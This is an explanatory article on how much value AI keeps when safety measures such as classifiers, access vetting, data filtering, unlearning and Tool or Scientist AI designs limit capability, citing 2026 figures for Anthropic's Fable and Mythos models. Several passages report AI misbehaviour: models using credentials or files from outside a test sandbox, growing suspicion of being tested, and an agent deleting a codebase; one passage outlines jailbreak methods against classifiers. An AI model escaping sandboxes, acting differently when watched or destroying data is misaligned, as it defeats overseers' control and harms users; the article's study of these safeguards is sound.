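# How much value AI keeps when safety measures limit its capabilities

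## What does the argument claim, and what is a capability cost?

A safety measure is any step in training, design, deployment or law that is meant to make harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what the models read and write, and keep people in charge of important decisions. Governments can add legal limits, including bans on building certain systems. Most safety measures make a system slower, more expensive to run, able to cover fewer subjects or less autonomous than it could otherwise be. A measure's capability cost is the useful performance, speed, scope or autonomy that the system loses because of it.

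Many researchers hold that society can afford the cost, because AI held well below its technical limits would still be worth an immense amount. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Safety measures cost capability.
2. Value does not fall to zero when capability falls.
3. The value that remains is very large.
4. So people can bear the cost.

Few people dispute the first step, but the capability cost could be almost any size. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, describes the two extremes. In the best case, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. In the worst case, making the system safe destroys all its performance, which leaves a choice between unsafe AI and no AI. The argument holds only if the actual cost is well below the worst case.

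One of the two main reasons to think AI keeps much of its value under safety limits is that most uses don't need the best AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people commonly ask chat systems for facts, summaries and ideas, and that such tasks very often don't require state-of-the-art intelligence. But the number of these tasks doesn't show how much of AI's value they account for, since one cure for a major disease might be worth more than a billion summaries.

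The other reason is that progress requires more than thinking. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, notes that if experiments and construction delay a benefit, AI slightly better than people might deliver it nearly as well as AI far better than them. If a drug takes five years to test, an AI that designs it in a day instead of a month shortens the total wait by less than 2%.

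The fourth step is the weakest as it stands. A large remainder doesn't by itself make a loss acceptable. Someone who gives up 99 million dollars for nothing and keeps one million is still rich, but has made a terrible bargain. Whether people can accept the loss of capability depends on how much danger the safety measure removes and whether rivals accept the same loss.

### Absolute value and retained share

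"Worth an immense amount" can refer to an AI system's absolute value or to its retained share. Absolute value is the value a system adds compared with having no AI. Retained share is that value divided by the absolute value of unrestricted AI, which is the most capable AI that people could build and use without safety measures. Suppose unrestricted AI would add 100 units of value to the world if all went well, while a limited system, which its makers deliberately keep below what is technically possible, would add 10. The limited system has an absolute value of 10 units and a retained share of 10%.

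If the value of unrestricted AI rises to 1,000 units and the limited system stays the same, the limited system's absolute value is still 10 units, but the retained share drops to 1%. So a person who expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to be extremely valuable has a reason to think the share is small, but no reason to think the absolute value is small. Evidence that limited AI has done many useful things raises the estimate of its absolute value but leaves the share almost as uncertain as before.

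*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If AI raised living standards everywhere to a level considered respectable in a rich country, world output would grow tenfold, and the gain would be worth about 13,500 trillion dollars today. If, for illustration, that were the whole value of unrestricted AI, a limited system with a retained share of 10% would be worth 1,350 trillion dollars, roughly a decade of the world's present output, and the limit would have cost 12,150 trillion dollars.

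Advocates of limited AI don't all make the same claim. Some claims are about its absolute value, and others are about theLimited share of AI's value that it would retain. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, makes both kinds. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants to rule out AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general, and to build Tool AI instead, meaning systems that assist people and stay under their control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he promises "huge utility" from such tools. He also makes the much bolder claim that by forgoing superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real cost.

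David Dalrymple, who launched a research programme on provably safe AI at the British funding agency ARIA, sets a much lower target of more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). This target applies only to an interim period of less than fifteen years, in which people would use the strongest systems only under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hopes it would be safe to release their full potential after that. An accompanying diagram puts the share at 20% if the programme succeeds, but that figure is an assumption in a simplified model. It also counts profit, which leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

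Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position somewhere between the two. His standard is that a safer route should provide roughly the "main" benefits of superintelligence, though it might be slower or more expensive. He calls an outcome that is safe but misses those benefits a "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's newsletter lists Russell and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to a view about how much of AI's value would remain under a ban. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, are more doubtful. They think a decision to forgo the benefits of advanced AI needs significant evidence and a careful weighing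 of costs. They remark that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since one could simply never build advanced AI.

### Putting a price on lost performance

Researchers usually discuss capability costs under the name "alignment tax" or "safety tax", broader terms that also cover money and time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) credits the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divided the question into whether a safe way of producing advanced AI could compete with other ways, and whether the finished product could do the jobs that people want from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

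Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, made finer distinctions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the drop in some capability between the unaligned model and the aligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

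Leike's figures come from OpenAI's early language models and are old, but they show how the three differ. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions, and this alignment training at first lowered its scores on some question-answering and translation tests. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Leike guessed that the development work had cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3, and noted that most of this expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. The wait had been about nine months for GPT-3 and had since shrunk to about three. Leike doubted, though, that the same techniques would keep working for much more capable models.

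A performance tax can even be negative. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but hadn't been trained to help users. This result counts against the first step of the argument, although the comparison left out legitimate requests that a safer model might refuse.

One way to measure a performance tax is to compare test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A fall from 80 points to 76, however, doesn't translate directly into an amount of money. Leike proposed measuring how much more computing the aligned model needs, while answering, to get from Z′ back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

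One way to use more computing is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. If it must always write two answers where one would have done, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, a model needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and 10 take four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, a tax of 30%. Leike's post multiplies four by 10% to get 40%, but this includes the one answer that each of the 10 tasks would have needed anyway. (Counted that way, always writing two answers would be a 200% tax.) In general, if a share p of tasks needs n answers and the rest need one, the tax is p × (n − 1).

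The conversion supports the larger argument by limiting the loss. If users can buy the old performance back, they never lose more than it costs to do so. For example, if an answer is worth $10 to a user and the computing costs 10 cents, the net gain is $9.90. A 100% tax doubles the computing cost and lowers the gain to $9.80, so the user keeps about 99% of it. Leike makes a similar point about using AI to do safety research. If the computing for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises that share only to 11%. In a competitive market, by contrast, Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive.

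The conversion doesn't measure how much safety a method adds in return for the tax. A method may have a low tax because it does little. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) therefore first fixes a safety level, set as a tolerated rate of violations on a particular test, and defines capability cost as the capability lost in bringing a model to that level. Canale would measure the loss either on a fixed set of tests or as the equivalent amount of training compute. This lets researchers compare methods, at least for one kind of risk at a time.

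### Four kinds of limit

Leike's rule also assumes that more computing can restore what the safety measure took away, which is often false. For example, if a model refuses a question every time, running it more won't produce an answer. How far the rule applies depends on the kind of limit the measure imposes. It helps to distinguish four kinds, from the mildest to the strictest.

The mildest kind of capability cost is overhead on an unchanged model. Anthropic screens the traffic of its Claude models with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Apart from those refusals, users had the same model, but it cost more to run. Leike's conversion fits this situation best.

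Blocking uses is a stricter limit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The model therefore has the ability, and the developer chooses who may use it. A virologist might lose most of what made the new model worth having, while someone drafting letters loses nothing.

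Other designs, including tool AI, go further and lack some ability altogether. The Singapore Consensus sorts these by whether they limit autonomy, generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car could outperform every human driver and still pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it can only drive. A developer can unlock a blocked ability for a trusted customer, as Anthropic did for the cyberdefenders, but can't unlock one the system lacks. Having the system write more answers won't supply the missing ability either.

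The strictest limit is a ceiling or delay on the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. It restricts what people may build next, whereas the milder limits affect a particular product. The ban on superintelligence that Bengio and Hinton endorsed is a ceiling. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes several forms of delay. A developer that is ahead might use its lead for safety work or drop out of the race entirely, or rival companies and countries might slow down together. Carlsmith supports building the means to delay development, and counts the later arrival of AI's benefits for people alive today among the drawbacks.

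We can learn little about one of these limits from evidence about the others, because each requires a different comparison. An engineer can measure overhead by running the same model with and without the filter. Measuring the loss from blocked uses also requires knowing what the blocked requests were worth, since 5% of sessions could account for 1% of a model's value or half of it. A design without autonomy has to be compared with a different product, perhaps an agent, which pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. A ceiling has to be compared with a superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so estimates of what the world is missing have to come from economic models and forecasts.

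The costs also change differently over time. Engineers can reduce overhead, and Anthropic reports that its second generation of classifiers refuses far less often than the first. A fixed ceiling probably sacrifices more value as knowledge advances, because the gap grows between what people could build and what they are allowed to build. A delay postpones the benefits, and people who die in the meantime never receive them.

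A 23.7% computing overhead doesn't imply that halting frontier AI development would sacrifice similarly little value. Likewise, the expectation that superintelligence will be worth a thousand times as much as today's AI is a serious objection to a permanent ceiling on capabilities, but not by itself to a filter that blocks instructions for making a bioweapon.

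## How much capability do today's safety measures cost?

The drawbacks of classifiers have been measured better than those of any other safety measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. One classifier checked each request for signs that the user wanted help with weapons of mass destruction, and another checked Claude's answer as it was written. Anthropic reports that in automated tests, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

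To find out what ordinary users lost, the researchers took a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of those conversations, too few to rule out chance. The 23.7% computing overhead was the clearer drawback. The team had built the classifiers from a small model to save money, but they were still language models that had to process the text going into and coming out of Claude.

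Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removed most of the computing overhead by using a linear probe to decide which exchanges need a separate classifier. The probe is a simple formula that computes a danger score from numbers Claude already produces internally while answering. They calculate that, for one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The separate classifier examines an exchange only if the probe's score is high, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic. Because a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the probe can be very sensitive without annoying users.

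The team compared four designs, including its own rebuilt version of the 2025 system:

| Design | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
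| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, the newest adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. How much refusals have fallen depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost nine-tenths. Compared with the rebuilt system in their own table, the fall is only about a third. The new system refuses about one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

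The safety gain is measured from very few events. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, attackers lose much more capability than users who aren't asking about weapons, who lose almost none. Two methods of getting past the older classifiers, splitting up the question and disguising the answer, cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

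### When a screen covers whole subjects

These classifiers reduce capability only slightly, partly because they look for a narrow set of requests. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 needed a much wider screen, because the model could help a skilled attacker with work that looks like ordinary research or programming. The screen covered most of biology and chemistry along with offensive cybersecurity, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests it caught. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it also set a "safety margin" by having the classifiers catch requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

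How much users lost depended on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

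Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting the weaker Opus 4.8 answer the questions it refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores were almost the same on its overall index, 75.14% and 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 93.18% and 55.56%. So if the model had simply refused, a scientist asking these questions would have lost about two-fifths of the correct answers. With Opus 4.8 answering instead, the loss can't have been more than about seven points, because the score was already that close to 100%.

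A substitute model seems to help less on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. These were different tasks, though, and the ones Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder.

The September 2026 release allows a cleaner comparison because Anthropic tested one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on technical computer work. Mythos 5.1, the version for approved organisations, scored 60.9%, and the public version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8%. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, and that none involve cybersecurity. The cybersecurity classifiers still intervened on some tasks, which lowered the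 public model's score by about 8%.

That figure is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the runs were independent, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to eleven points. Anthropic also attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise" safeguards. If that is right, the model that customers got should have lost less.

The wide screen's interventions have fallen quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology diversions. The September release brought about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session. In November, Fable 5.2 cut biology blocks by another 40% and cybersecurity blocks by another 60%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combined, these reductions leave about 9%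 of the original biology interventions and 16% of the original cybersecurity ones, though this is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured them on different mixes of products. Anthropic says protection is as strong as before. If so, much of the capability originally lost to the screen was lost because the screen was imprecise.

Safety measures can also reduce capability suddenly. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone on 12 June. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 before the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. To get Fable 5 back online, it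 trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. If Anthropic's account is right, users lost a good deal of capability for little extra security.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model can make the product less safe. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1, as reported by paddo, 64% of requests in one set of simulated attacks triggered a switch to a weaker model. Every successful attack came through the weaker model, and none came through Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. These were cybersecurity tasks designed to look dangerous, so the switching rate is a poor guide to normal use. Still, sending the most suspicious requests to a model with weaker defences is a drawback of the design.

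### What rationing costs defenders and biologists

Better classifiers can't restore all the capability lost to safety measures, because harmless and harmful requests sometimes have the same wording, and the wording doesn't reveal who sent them. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can only make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

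Developers limit access by vetting customers. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and planned to add some biology researchers. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November security and biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

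The first Fable gave cyber defenders without approval little new capability in their own field. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 was far ahead at skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw). Since September, ordinary users have been able to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable, but they still can't use it for penetration testing (staged attacks on one's own systems) or for writing exploits. Defenders use both to learn which flaws matter most.

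The gap between Mythos and the next-best model gives some idea of how much capability is lost to rationing. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mythos therefore found about 150 more and missed 44% fewer. Known vulnerabilities may appear in a model's training data, so the results could be different for new ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

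Some defenders get part of this benefit indirectly. Anthropic's business customers can use Claude Security, a product that scans their code with Mythos 5.2 and tracks whether they fix what it finds. Customers receive the model's findings but can't direct the model at someone else's systems. This might preserve most of the value for the owner of a large codebase, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to investigate a new kind of attack.

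Biologists face a wider restriction, because virology, toxicology and molecular design all set off the classifiers. In August Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists were missing a lot. Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the designed proteins bound to their targets, across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. But the fair comparison is between Mythos and what an excluded biologist can still use, which is an Opus model and whatever specialised software the laboratory has.

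Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* gives such a comparison, quoting Anthropic's report on a safety exercise. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce their work without the AI, and that teams using Opus 5.5 would have needed 8.4. If the two exercises were alike, Opus 5.5, the weaker model, gave a little over half as much help. But the graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a day of this work may be worth much less than a day of successful research.

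Faster protein design also doesn't speed up the arrival of medicines by the same factor. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic notes that much of the work of speeding up drug development involves policy and operational bottlenecks. Rationing therefore probably hurts patients less than it hurts protein designers, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Changing what the model knows

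Classifiers and rationing leave the model intact. Other safety measures change the model itself, so their side effects can reach every user.

One safety measure is to filter dangerous material out of the training data before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less well when a model can search the web.

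"Unrelated" is an important qualification because biologists care about the related abilities, and a filter broad enough to remove anything that might be dangerous would also remove useful biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, mention programming as a similar case, since it's among the most valuable things AI does but attackers need it too. They add that filtering seems to work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. Developers also can't be sure of catching every harmful document in a very large dataset.

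Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training, usually by adjusting the model until it performs badly on the unwanted subject. It avoids the expense of retraining from scratch. But Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which people reversed unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. If anyone can download and modify a model, unlearning may reduce its capabilities slightly and still provide very little protection. This is less of a risk for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

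Most developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that this can weaken reasoning in models that work through a problem at length before answering. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, cites their finding that reasoning suffered more than other abilities. One explanation is that these models learn to reason through careful training on long solutions, and later training on refusals partly overwrites that skill.

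More careful methods have since made the loss of capability much smaller. Mou and colleagues (2025) limited safety training to a small set of adjustments that barely overlap with the model's other abilities, and kept performance within 1% of the original. Young's estimate of the overlap makes this plausible. If the adjustments use 8 of 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated ability should change by about 8/4,096, or 0.2%. Niu and colleagues (2026) kept safety training from changing the model along directions that matter for general abilities. Performance fell by less than 1% on most tests but by more on mathematics and coding, two of the most valuable things these models do.

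### When is a trade-off unavoidable?

Young proposes a mathematical explanation for why safety training reduces some abilities and not others. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training moves the points by at most a distance B, which keeps the new model close to the old one. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the points move in the safety direction, and the change in a capability, ΔC, is how far they move in that capability's direction.

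With one capability, at an angle α to safety, Young proves that the greatest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

At 90° the two are independent, and training can achieve the full safety gain of B without changing capability. At 120° the full gain reduces capability by half of B. A developer who insists on losing no capability can set ΔC to zero and still get B sin α, about 87% of the maximum, so in this model the last 13% or so of the safety gain accounts for all of the capability loss.

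At an angle of 0°, Young's equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young gets the sign wrong and describes this as the worst case, in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. That trade-off occurs at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC and each unit of safety gained requires losing a unit of capability. Young's "tax rate" is the square of the angle's cosine, which equals 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the best case from the worst. A high rate does mean that safety can't change while capability stays fixed.

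Models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If that overlap is random, the theory predicts that it adds about m/d to the tax rate, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it adds 2.5% in 4,000 dimensions and 0.6% in 16,000. This part of the tax would disappear as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grew just as fast. Another part would remain, because some skills are inherently related to danger. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on understanding what a reader believes, and that useful and dangerous compounds rely on the same chemistry.

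Young proves only the geometry, and only under the assumptions that safety and capability are straight directions and that training makes small changes. The claims about scale and particular skills are predictions. Young reports no experiments, but proposes measuring the tax on each task in small and large versions of a model to see where it shrinks. The theory also deals with average behaviour. Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that must stay safe against a determined attacker, the situation Anthropic designed its classifiers for.

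### Turning lost capability into lost time

A loss of a few points on a test means little to most people, so it helps to convert it into the time AI progress takes to make it up. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, a safety measure that lowers a model's score by 3 points sets its users back 3/14 of a year, or about 2.6 months.

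By the same conversion, the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline correspond to about 0.7 points of progress, though the public frontier didn't slip by 0.7 points. Users used older models for those 19 days and then recovered everything they had lost. A permanent 3-point loss would keep users 2.6 months behind, because each new model would have the same handicap.

On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 42.0% in June and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% twelve weeks later. At that pace, the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 equals about a month of progress. This estimate relies on only two releases, and more precise safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

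People whom the safeguards limit to Opus models have to wait for an Opus model to catch up with an earlier Fable. By September, Opus 5 had passed June's Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, scoring 52.3% to Fable's 42.0%, and had matched it within the margin of error on a related test of scientific research. This suggests a lag of less than three months for general technical work. The lag may well be longer in biology, where the safeguards prevent the test from measuring Fable's own ability.

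Months of progress are a convenient unit for lost capability, but they can mislead. An average score hides losses that fall on a few people, so a measure that removed all virology capability might barely change the index. The number of months also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same 3-point loss would equal 1.3 months, although users would be missing just as much capability. And waiting doesn't always restore the lost ability, because a classifier that blocks exploit-writing this year will probably block it next year too.

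The conversion also assumes that the safety measure does not affect the pace of progress. If a rule slowed the index's growth from 14 points a year to 12, the gap would be 2 points after one year and 10 after five. The assumption is reasonable for filters and safety training, because they affect a finished product or one stage of making it, but it fails for a limit on the frontier.

The value lost to a delay depends on what is delayed, so even a correct number of months doesn't measure it. A delay of 2.6 months in better holiday planning is trivial, but the same delay in a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month would mean 2,600 more deaths, if everything else about the treatment stays the same.

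### Can safety measures add value?

The comparison so far assumes that the company would have released the same model without safeguards, which it might not have done. Anthropic says it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months without the broad biology classifier. If the wait had been two months, a screen that diverted 5% of sessions over that time would have affected as many sessions as a three-day shutdown. By that standard, users gained far more from the earlier release than they lost to the screen, although biologists bore most of the loss and programmers got most of the benefit. This argument depends on Anthropic's claim about the delay, and it doesn't apply to a developer who would have released the model without the classifier.

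Training that makes a model behave better can also make it more useful. For example, hired raters preferred the small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. But that training mainly taught the model to do what users ask, so the raters' preference is unsurprising. Protection against misuse involves refusing some requests, and the InstructGPT result doesn't show that this also makes a model more useful.

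Reliability is a better example, particularly for agents. The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety named concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. If an agent saves a company $100 on each task but causes $20,000 of damage once in 100 tasks, the company loses $100 per task on average. With a safety measure that halved the savings but cut the accidents to one in 1,000 tasks, the company would instead gain $30 per task. The Singapore group's view is expert opinion, however, and the group did not estimate how much adoption would rise if agents were safer.

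Recent models show that safety and capability can at least improve together. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models became more capable over the same months. Some of the improvement in safety may be limited to tests, since suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models.

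Other safety measures drive customers away. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to help it detect attacks that span many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because the data retention would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic later offered eligible businesses an exemption and developed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

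## Which limited kinds of AI have been proposed, and what do they give up?

Filters and vetted access restrict what people can do with a highly capable model. Some researchers would rather build a system that lacks an ability it would need to escape human control. The value lost depends on which ability is missing.

Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can adapt to, and intelligence is how competently it does them. The initials spell AGI, and Aguirre keeps that term for a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts, a higher bar than matching people in general. Most existing systems have only one or two of the properties:

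| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Future driverless car, better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| Very capable system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI, in Aguirre's sense | High | High | High |

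Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties, thinks those with two take a major effort to manage, and would ban those with all three. He doesn't claim that everything short of AGI is safe. He compares such systems to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

The Singapore Consensus sorts limited designs by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and gives ways to reduce each. Developers can reduce autonomy by confining an agent to a sandbox, where its mistakes do little damage. (In July 2025 an agent without enough confinement deleted a software company's entire codebase.) They can reduce generality through unlearning, and limit intelligence by using a model no more capable than the task requires. The Consensus warns that these methods aren't always reliable or competitive in practice.

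An AI without autonomy needs somebody to approve or carry out its work, which takes human time. Giving up generality means building a separate system for each field and perhaps missing discoveries that draw on several. A cap on intelligence doesn't reduce an AI's value on easy tasks, but it can eliminate that value on tasks above the cap.

### Tool AI

The term "Tool AI" predates Aguirre's proposal and used to have a narrower meaning. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as his example. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then take it, whereas Karnofsky's tools give up action altogether.

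Aguirre's Tool AI gives up less. It can combine general-purpose AI of roughly ordinary human ability with narrow systems that are far better than people, and it can include agents with a narrow job. A tool for drug research might combine a language model that reads papers with a specialised model that predicts how molecules bind. Ordinary software would pass results between them and stop for a chemist's approval before ordering anything. The whole system would be general and capable, but no single part would be close to AGI, and people could monitor what passes between the parts.

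The other requirement is guaranteed control. People must make the key decisions, and where a system acts alone, its developer must estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as aircraft makers do. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide many of these guarantees. Dalrymple's programme also aims to use proofs, with a gatekeeper that lets an AI act only when the action provably meets a safety specification.

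In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre expects Tool AIs to provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". His definition requires them to be controllable, so the open question is how useful a system can be and still qualify. Engineers can currently prove simple properties of short programs, but according to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. A regulator who enforced the definition strictly today would have to reject many of the general-purpose models that people already find useful.

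### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps generality and intelligence but gives up autonomy. It would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and on how short it is:

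P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

L is the theory's length in bits, so ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024 unless it also fits the data better. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions by weight. Suppose two equally long theories explain everything known about a drug equally well, but one puts the risk of liver damage at 2% and the other at 30%. The Scientist AI should report 16%, while a model that happened to use only the lower-risk theory would report 2%.

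Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act in the world, and goals. Removing any one of these should prevent most loss of control, but for extra safety they propose a system with no goals and almost no way to act. It learns from a fixed body of data, outputs only probabilities, and keeps no memory between questions.

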